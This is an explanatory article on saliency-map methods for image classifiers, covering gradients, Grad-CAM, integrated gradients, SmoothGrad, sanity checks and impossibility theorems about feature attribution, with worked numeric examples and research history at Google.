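# Saliency maps, sanity checks and concept activation vectors: Google Brain's work on explaining image classifiers

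## What a saliency map is and who at Google worked on it

A saliency map is an array of numbers in the shape of an image. Each number scores one pixel for its importance to the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to a category such as "gazelle" or "tiger cat". People usually view the map as a heatmap, with the high-scoring pixels bright, and use it to judge what the classifier responded to. Saliency maps are also called sensitivity maps or pixel attribution maps, and a single pixel's score is called its attribution. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at Google, many of them in its deep-learning group Google Brain, published new ways of explaining classifiers, along with tests that several established kinds of saliency map failed.

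Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give an example of how a saliency map can be useful. They took a network that already recognized everyday objects and trained it further to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the search engine but less well, at 82%, on a separate test. The saliency maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then checked the search results and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the class sizes the same, and the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The maps only had to suggest a problem here, because the researchers could confirm it by counting the pictures and retraining the network, whereas a user without such a check has to rely on the map alone.

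### How a classifier arrives at a score

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers made of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The usual function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation, and the vector of a layer's outputs is also called its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels.

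Most of the layers in an image classifier are convolutional. Each convolutional layer slides small sets of weights across the picture, and each set produces a grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever its pattern occurs. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman studied a network with five convolutional layers, followed by layers in which every unit receives the output of the whole previous layer. The last layer has 1,000 outputs, one for each category in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labeled training photographs. The network's top-ranked category was wrong for 39.7% of the validation images, a respectable error rate at the time.

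Those final outputs are the logits, the raw scores of the classes, and the model predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Explanations usually start from the logit, because a class's probability can rise just because another class's logit falls. If "dog" and "cat" are the only classes and both have a logit of 2, each gets 50%. Lowering the cat logit to 0 raises the dog probability to 88%.

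The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes when that pixel changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes this rate for every pixel in a single backward pass from the logit to the image. At each ReLU, it passes the gradient through if the unit was active for this image and blocks it otherwise.

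### Four ways to make a map

The plain gradient is the oldest of the four methods here. Write S for the logit of the class in question and x for the image; the map is then

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Simonyan and colleagues justified using the gradient by analogy with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight measures how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but its logit is roughly linear very close to a given image, with the gradient as its weights. To get one value per pixel, they took the gradient's absolute values and kept the largest of the three color values.

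Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value:

$$E_{\text{g}\odot\text{i}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

A two-pixel image shows how the plain gradient differs from gradient times input. Let brightness run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the logit be S = 4x₁ + x₂. Suppose the first pixel is dim, x₁ = 0.2, and the second is white, x₂ = 1, so the logit is 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. The plain gradient scores the pixels 4 and 1. Gradient times input scores them 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and 1 × 1 = 1, which reverses their order. Both answers are correct. The gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, while the product measures a pixel's contribution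 to the current score, though a heatmap looks much the same whichever one it shows. Changing the first pixel by 0.1 moves the logit by 0.4, and the same change in the second moves it by only 0.1, but blacking out the first pixel lowers the logit by 0.8 and blacking out the second lowers it by 1.

The product gives a pixel with value 0 a score of 0, however large its weight. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that if black is 0, the map for a classifier that correctly finds a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. They add that an edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even where the gradients have none.

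Both methods also fail where the gradient is zero. In a toy network from Shrikumar and colleagues, the output is 0.5 when both inputs are 0 and falls to 0.1 when both are −1. At the second point a ReLU has switched off, so both gradients are zero and both methods give each input a score of zero, even though changing the inputs moved the output by 0.4. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which deals with this by accumulating gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one.

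Guided backpropagation changes the backward sweep itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted to see which patterns excite the higher units of a network, and proposed to delete negative signals on the way down. If f is the value of a ReLU unit on the forward pass and R is the signal that reaches it from above, the signal it sends on is

$$R' = \mathbf{1}[f > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\;R$$

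where each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation has only the first bracket. Take an active unit: a signal of +3 gets through under either rule, whereas a signal of −3 gets through in ordinary backpropagation and becomes 0 in the guided version. The resulting pictures are crisp. They are also no longer gradients; Springenberg and colleagues themselves call the result "an imputed version" of one. And because the rule throws away every negative signal, the map cannot show which parts of an image count against a class, a drawback that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, single out in their review.

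Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, stops before it gets to the pixels. It works with the feature maps A¹, A², … of the last convolutional layer, where the network still keeps track of position but its units respond to things like object parts. For each feature map, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit over all Z cells of the grid, which yields one weight per map. It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

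$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

If two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where their activations are 4 and 3 scores 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. A cell where the activations are 0 and 3 scores −0.6, which is set to zero because a negative score is evidence against the class. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid is only 14 by 14 cells, so the software stretches it to the size of the photograph, which produces a soft blob. The blob tends to cover the right object. In a picture of a cat and a dog, it covers the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for both classes.

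Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the two, pixel by pixel, after the stretching:

$$E_{\text{Guided Grad-CAM}} = E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} \odot E_{\text{guided backprop}}$$

The blob determines which region is kept, and guided backpropagation fills in the detail, such as the cat's stripes. Any flaws in that detail therefore carry over to the combination.

### Why nobody can look up the right map

A classifier's predictions can be checked against labels, but there is no comparable list of correct saliency maps. Part of the difficulty, according to Wang and colleagues, is that an image has as many unknown scores as pixels and only one prediction to determine them. In the two-pixel example, if the scores must add up to the logit of 1.8, they could be 0.8 and 1, 1.8 and 0, or any other pair with that sum. That requirement is itself a choice, and the plain gradient, which gives scores of 4 and 1, does not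 meet it. There is also no agreed mathematical definition of "importance".

An obvious way to test a saliency map is to remove the pixels it marks as important and see whether the logit falls. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data, which could lower the logit by itself. They also objected to checking maps against boxes that people draw around the object. In their example, a picture of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, the method also gave weight to pixels on the leaf. That may be a fault in the method, or the network may really use leaves to recognize the butterfly, in which case comparing the map with the box would make an accurate map look wrong. They could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method, so they instead stated properties that any good method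 should have.

The speckle in plain gradient maps raises the same problem. Many of the bright pixels look random to people. Smilkov and colleagues say the scattered pixels might be central to how the network decides, but they suspect that the speckle instead comes from the gradient fluctuating over tiny distances. They had no ground truth, so they judged maps by eye, for example by whether the highlights stayed on the object.

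A saliency map can look good for reasons that have little to do with the network, so people can't judge by eye what is usually called its faithfulness. Selvaraju and colleagues define faithfulness as the ability of a visualization "to accurately explain the function learned by the model". They expect a trade-off between faithfulness and readability, because the only completely faithful explanation would be the full description of the network, which nobody can take in.

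Their own experiments include a small example of a more attractive map being less informative. They showed 43 online workers maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which of the two each map depicted. With guided backpropagation the workers got 44% right, no better than guessing. Deconvolution, an older related method, gave 53%, although the researchers found its maps less attractive, and Guided Grad-CAM gave 61%. They measured faithfulness separately, by covering patches of each image one at a time, recording how the score changed, and comparing the result with each map. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 no relation, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better, but both figures are low, and the test relies on partly covered images, which are open to the objection about unfamiliar pictures.

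In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no classifier or training data, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. A viewer who already expects the network to rely on the bird will accept the bird's outline as a sensible explanation of the label "bird". To test saliency methods, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, or trained it on shuffled labels, and checked whether the map changed.

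### People and dates

The four basic methods came from outside Google. The plain gradient map is from Oxford (2013), guided backpropagation is from Freiburg (2014), and Grad-CAM is from Virginia Tech and Georgia Tech (2016). A Stanford group described gradient times input in 2016. Google's contributions began with integrated gradients in March 2017. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of an image, followed in June. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* appeared that November and explains predictions through human concepts instead of pixels.

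"Google Brain" is a loose label for this work. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, who devised integrated gradients, list their affiliation as "Google Inc., Mountain View" and do not mention Brain. The SmoothGrad paper, which Been Kim co-wrote, also lists only "Google Inc." Kim is the last author of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which lists both Google Brain and the University of California, Berkeley. Its first author, Julius Adebayo, gives an MIT address, and a footnote credits the Google AI Residency Program, a research training scheme. Adebayo and colleagues thank Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) for code, as it had released open-source versions of the methods they tested. They presented the paper as a spotlight at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2018. Sara Hooker, Kim, Adebayo, Pieter-Jan Kindermans and four others had written a paper on the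 unreliability of saliency methods in 2017.

The inventors of integrated gradients were in contact with their critics. In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) disputed what an early version of the randomization results implied for the method. They again listed their affiliation as Google Inc. and thanked Adebayo and Kim for helpful discussions.

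## Integrated gradients: dividing a prediction among pixels

In the toy network of Shrikumar and colleagues, the gradient was zero although the inputs had changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show the same problem with a network that has only one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. This flattening is called saturation. Suppose the input is 2 and the baseline, or reference input, is 0. The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so x accounts for the entire rise. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0 there.

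Integrated gradients avoids the problem by using gradients from the whole way between the baseline and the input. For an image, the baseline x′ is often all black. The method brightens the black picture in stages until it becomes the actual image x, and takes the gradient at each stage. A pixel's attribution is its average gradient along the way, multiplied by its total change in value:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

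Here F is the output being explained, a logit or a probability, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the rise in the output. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so with a black baseline integrated gradients gives the same scores as gradient times input.

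Software replaces the integral with a sum over m equally spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each step takes one gradient computation. With five steps the example gives 0.8, because two of the five points (0.4 and 0.8) fall on the slope. With 25 steps it gives 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They recommend adding up the attributions, comparing the total with the difference between the two outputs, and using more steps if the two differ. This check detects numerical error but not a poor choice of baseline, because the totals should match for any baseline.

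### The axioms behind the method

Sundararajan and colleagues chose this formula because it has the properties they had asked for, which they call axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. A feature that never affects the output gets zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. |
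| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and both have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions. |

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation fail the first half of sensitivity: both give x a score of 0 in the example above. Two other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, get past flat regions by working with finite differences instead of gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues found that these two break implementation invariance, and constructed a pair of networks to prove it:

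$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The formulas look different but always produce the same output. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation each give different attributions for the two networks. Both methods backpropagate finite differences instead of gradients, and the chain rule that backpropagation uses to combine successive layers does not hold in general for finite differences.

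Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at stage α. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating from 0 to 1 turns the left side into g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), and the right side into the sum of the attributions.

The 2017 paper required only that F be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that these conditions do not guarantee completeness. Cantor's staircase, for example, is continuous and rises from 0 to 1, but its derivative is 0 almost everywhere, so the attribution would be 0 for a change of 1. Another problem is that the partial derivatives of max(x₁, x₂) do not exist anywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to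 (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas proved completeness under two stricter conditions, which they consider suitable for common networks. The change in output must never exceed some fixed multiple of the change in input, and F must be differentiable at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input.

Completeness lets a user add up the attributions of a group of features and read the total as a share of the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. In a related network, they noticed that several atoms in the same molecule had identical attributions despite having different neighbors. This suggested a flaw, and when they inspected the architecture, they found that it did not fully combine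 the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

### How far the uniqueness claim holds

Many other methods also divide F(x) − F(x′) completely. Integrating the gradient along any other path from the baseline to the input gives the same total as the straight line, but the shares can change. For F = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature ½. If x₁ rises to 1 before x₂ starts to rise, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1, because changing x₁ has no effect while x₂ is 0.

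Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line in two steps. They first claimed that such path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second half of sensitivity. They then claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that also preserves symmetry. Mathematicians later found errors in both steps.

The first step uses a theorem from economics, by Eric Friedman, about sharing the cost of a project among the people who use it. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, noticed that the theorem assumes a total cost that never falls when someone demands more, and shares that are never negative. Neither assumption fits a classifier, whose logit can fall when a pixel gets brighter. Without these assumptions, methods using routes on which a pixel brightens and then darkens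 again also satisfy the axioms, and Friedman's theorem does not cover them. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no attribution may be negative if moving features from the baseline toward the input never lowers the output. The methods that also satisfy this axiom are averages over routes on which no pixel reverses direction.

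The second step fails because the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have the same starting value and the same final value. If one pixel ends at 0.2 and the other at 1, the axiom does not constrain the route. Lerma and Lucas constructed a route that is straight whenever the axiom applies and bends otherwise. They call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to stop using the straight line.

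Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved uniqueness again from stronger axioms. One proof adds the requirement that attributions stay the same under a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, if the user also converts the baseline and the model. Another starts from how a method divides a product among its factors. For F = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with a baseline of zero and both inputs equal to 2, integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101, in proportion to the exponents. The Shapley value, an alternative from game theory, gives each feature half, because it switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders.

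Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the first division fairer, but that doesn't make the Shapley value wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues compared the two methods on min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley value again gives each feature half, since the output stays at 0 until both have switched to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best attribution method exists. The uniqueness proofs are sound, but they justify choosing a method only if one accepts their axioms.

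*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) objects to the axioms themselves, arguing that completeness, linearity and the second half of sensitivity leave too little freedom in choosing a method. For a smooth model, any method that satisfies all three must equal the gradient times the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also meets a continuity condition, the remainder has an upper bound that grows with the model's curvature and number of features. When the curvature is small, every such method is close to gradient times input, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that its known faults may carry over to the others. The bound is loose for image classifiers, which have many features and can curve very sharply where a ReLU bends. In a smoothed version of the saturating function above, the gradient part is almost 0 and the remainder, at almost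 1, makes up nearly all of the attribution.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity. They first assign attributions to simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then build other models by adding these functions together. Different rules for attributing the simple functions lead to different known methods. With two features, one natural rule scores the first by holding it at its actual value and averaging the output over all values of the second. The choice of rules makes the construction more flexible, but someone still has to make that choice.

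### Choosing the baseline

Because the formula multiplies by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline always gets an attribution of zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores zero, as it does with gradient times input, even if the network recognizes a blackbird by its color. Sundararajan and Taly note that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are black. These pixels score zero whatever the network's weights are, which complicates any comparison between a trained network and a randomized one.

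Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with an output near zero, so that the attributions add up to nearly the whole score. They also said the baseline should contain no signal. A picture of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, would meet the first condition, but the attributions could then reflect the alteration. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the second. They preferred black because it may make edges look cleaner.

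Lundstrom and colleagues list several remedies that others have tried. A tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, averages the attributions from a black and a white baseline. Erion and colleagues (2021) objected that solid black and white images are unlike anything in the training data, so they used training images as baselines and averaged the results. Others have used blurred or noisy baselines, or a path that gradually removes blur from the photograph.

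Averaging the attributions from black and white baselines helps with the blackbird, but mid-gray pixels can then get an attribution of zero. For example, a one-pixel detector of darkness might compute F = 1 − x, where x is 0 for black and 1 for white. A black pixel gets 0 from the black baseline and 1 from the white one, for an average of 0.5. A mid-gray pixel, x = 0.5, gets −0.5 from the black baseline and 0.5 from the white one, for an average of 0. In any linear model, averaging the two is the same as using a mid-gray baseline.

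XRAI, a Google method that Andrei Kapishnikov and three colleagues published in 2019, changes the procedure by working with regions instead of single pixels. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes it as using masks to find the regions that change the class probability most. A score for a whole region also covers any black pixels inside it.

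*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) keeps the baseline but adapts the route to the model, to remove noise that builds up along the straight line. The paper includes a proof that the method preserves symmetry. If two interchangeable pixels have equal values in the baseline and in the image, they change at the same rate whenever they are equal, so they stay equal along the whole route. The attributions still add up, as they do on any suitable route. However, the method does not guarantee linearity for arbitrary combinations of models, because a combined model may have a different route from either of its parts.

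None of these remedies identifies a correct baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys 105 works and concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. It proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions, so that readers of a published heatmap know which baseline and path produced it.

### What complete and linear attributions cannot tell a user

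People often want to know how a model would respond to a slightly different input, such as whether the score would go up if a pixel were brighter, or whether the model reacts to the watermark on an X-ray at all. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that using complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients and the Shapley-based method SHAP, to answer such questions is in general no better than guessing. Blair Bilodeau did the work as an intern at Google Brain. Been Kim is a coauthor, and Qiqi Yan, one of the inventors of integrated gradients, gave feedback.

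A one-pixel image is enough to show the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the pixel's value 0.8. With only one pixel, completeness fixes the attribution at F(0.8) − F(0). Here are three small networks and what happens when the pixel brightens to 0.9:

| Network | F(0) | F(0.8) | Attribution | F(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 2x − 3 ReLU(x − 0.6) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
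| −x + 2 ReLU(x − 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The first two networks have the same attribution, but brightening the pixel raises the output of one and lowers that of the other. The third has an attribution of zero, yet its output also changes. In each case the attribution correctly measures the difference from the baseline. The user is asking about behavior near 0.8, where the function can slope either way without affecting that difference.

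The general theorem compares any two behaviors A and B that a model might show when one feature moves within a small distance of its current value. A user sees only the attributions and decides between A and B by some rule, possibly with a coin toss. Let p_A be the lowest probability, over all models that behave like A, that the rule answers "A", and define p_B in the same way. Then

$$p_A + p_B \le 1$$

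A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The proof shows that for any local behavior and any attribution value, some model has both, so the attribution doesn't determine the local behavior.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the small neighborhood the user asks about, as a black baseline does for a bright pixel. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behavior in question with linear pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size are. The theorem covers distributions of baselines too, so averaging over baselines does not help. Changing the route does not help either, so the theorem also applies to guided integrated gradients. This is because the proof uses linearity only for models that are sums of one-feature functions, and in such a model every route gives a feature the same attribution, which is the change in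 that feature's own function.

p_A and p_B describe the worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theorem does not rule out the possibility that training produces only well-behaved models. They offer two further pieces of evidence. For a family of simple curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, they proved that under certain baselines the sign of the attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell and how much it varied. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around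 the input, did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

The image experiments test single pixels, ten at a time, but most people read a heatmap by region. The experiments therefore do not settle how reliable attributions are for regions, although the theorem itself extends to groups of features. The theorem's practical importance is clearest when someone acts on an attribution value. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The third network in the table shows why that inference can fail.

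The main theorem of *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is a different negative result. It states that when features carry nearly the same information, as neighboring pixels often do, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here may not mean that the attributions add up. The argument rests on the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. The proof checker Lean has verified the logic of the theorems, but not how well their assumptions describe a given classifier.

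### What a user can still find out

Every method that Bilodeau and colleagues tested recovers the behavior of a linear model exactly. The plain gradient depends only on the model near the input, so it is reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input, while integrated gradients may not be. They also mention that XRAI and other masking methods do better in practice on many tasks, though nobody has yet proved when these methods can be trusted.

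For larger changes, the user can query the model directly. Suppose the output never changes more than L times as fast as a pixel, and the user wants to distinguish a pixel with no effect from one that can shift the output by at least ε when it moves by up to δ. Trying n random values in that range never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

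With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary together. For ten pixels, such as a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 evaluations.

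## SmoothGrad: averaging maps over noisy copies of an image

The plain gradient predicts how a logit responds to a small enough change in a pixel, but in a deep ReLU network that change may have to be very small. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the logit is a linear function of the pixels, with a constant gradient, as long as no unit switches on or off. When a unit switches, the gradient can jump. In a large network, many of these jumps may lie between two images that people cannot tell apart.

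Smilkov and colleagues showed this with a photograph and a copy with a little noise added. They moved from one to the other in small steps and plotted the gradients for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel. The three gradients fluctuated strongly, even though the network classified every image along the way correctly. The team concluded that the gradient at any one point is less meaningful than the average over nearby points, and proposed SmoothGrad to estimate that average.

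Other papers disagree about what causes the speckle. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, agrees that rapid variation is the cause and calls it the shattered gradients problem. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) instead attributes the speckle to the forward pass, in which networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes the cause as uncertain.

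### The procedure and its settings

SmoothGrad needs an image, a class, a noise level σ and a number of copies n.

1. Draw a random number for every pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add it to the image.
2. Compute the saliency map of the noisy copy for the chosen class.
3. Repeat with fresh noise until there are n maps.
4. Average the maps pixel by pixel.

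If E is the original method and g₁, …, gₙ are the noise images, the result is

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} E(x + g_k)$$

SmoothGrad usually averages plain gradient maps, but it can also average maps from integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. It inherits faults of the underlying method, such as sensitivity to a constant shift in the input.

Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. They found that 10% to 20% usually removed the speckle while keeping the structure of the image, though the best level varied between images. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies. The random error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 50 copies leave about a seventh of the error of a single copy. Halving that error would take 200 copies, each with its own gradient computation.

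They also tried adding noise to the training images, an established way to prevent overfitting. This made the maps cleaner too, and combining it with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps. Training with noise produces a different classifier, whereas SmoothGrad changes only the map. If the noise-trained classifier is the one in use, its plain gradient describes it directly.

### The blurred function behind the map

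Averaging gradients over noise gives the same result as first averaging the outputs and then taking the gradient. For a function f of one pixel and normal noise ε,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f'(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the slope of a blurred version of f, in which each output is replaced by a weighted average of the outputs for nearby images. With enough copies, SmoothGrad therefore gives the exact gradient of this blurred function rather than of the deployed one.

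Suppose a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1 and

$$f(x) = x + 0.04\sin(25x)$$

This function stays within 0.04 of the straight line x, but its slope varies between 0 and 2. The slope is about 2 at x = 0.50 and about 0 at x = 0.63. Blurring the function with σ = 0.1, a noise level of 10%, shrinks the wave to 4% of its height and keeps the slope between 0.96 and 1.04. The blurred slope is a better guide to what a visible change in brightness would do.

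A detector with f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5) responds only when the pixel's brightness x is above 0.5. At x = 0.4, its output is 0 and stays 0 if the pixel brightens by less than 0.1, so the gradient is correctly 0. With the same noise, about 16% of the copies are above the threshold, where the slope is 1. SmoothGrad therefore gives 0.16, which would mislead a user who took it as the detector's response to slight brightening.

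Changing the noise level can change which of two pixels ranks higher. Suppose the logit is 0.04 sin(25x₁) + 0.5x₂, with x₁ = 0.5. The plain gradient scores the pixels 1 and 0.5. At 2% noise SmoothGrad gives 0.88 and 0.5, and at 10% it gives 0.04 and 0.5. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain the general pattern by frequency, or how rapidly the output varies as a pixel's value changes. Taking a gradient amplifies rapid variation and adding noise suppresses it, so each noise level shows mainly one band of frequencies. They warn that users may be tempted to pick the level whose map matches their expectations. They propose a way to combine maps from several levels, and a rule that selects the level that extracts the most information about the classifier, whether or not a person would find that information relevant.

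Some of the noisy copies are also not valid images. If 0 is black, noise pushes a black pixel below 0 half the time, and the maps for these invalid images are included in the average. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range samples. It measures this part by the probability of leaving the valid range, which it reports to be as high as 12.6%.

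Sarpong and Commey point out that taking absolute values before averaging produces a map that is not the gradient of any smoothed model. In the two-pixel example at 10% noise, the first pixel would score 0.64 instead of 0.04, because its upward and downward slopes would no longer cancel. The "SmoothGrad" maps in two papers may therefore show quite different quantities.

### The connection with LIME

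To fit its simple model around an input, LIME alters the input many times and records the model's outputs. It does not use gradients, but Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that a simplified version gives the same explanation as SmoothGrad when the number of samples is large. Their version, C-LIME, adds normal noise to the input and fits a linear model to the outputs by least squares. For independent noise of standard deviation σ on every feature, both methods converge to

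$$\frac{\text{cov}\big(a_i, f(a)\big)}{\sigma^2}$$

where a is a noisy copy of the input and aᵢ is its i-th feature. For the threshold detector, the best straight line through the outputs of the noisy copies also has a slope of 0.16. A user who can only query a model could thus estimate its SmoothGrad map without access to its gradients.

The theorem does not cover LIME as people normally run it. C-LIME leaves out the original method's extra weight on nearby samples, its optional penalty for complicated explanations and its default sorting of each feature's values into bins.

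Even where SmoothGrad and C-LIME would agree given unlimited samples, they may need very different numbers of samples. For SmoothGrad, the number that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while for C-LIME it grows slightly faster than the number of features. An image can have hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so the difference is large. In experiments on synthetic data and on data from online shopping and finance, both methods needed far fewer samples than these guarantees are based on, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

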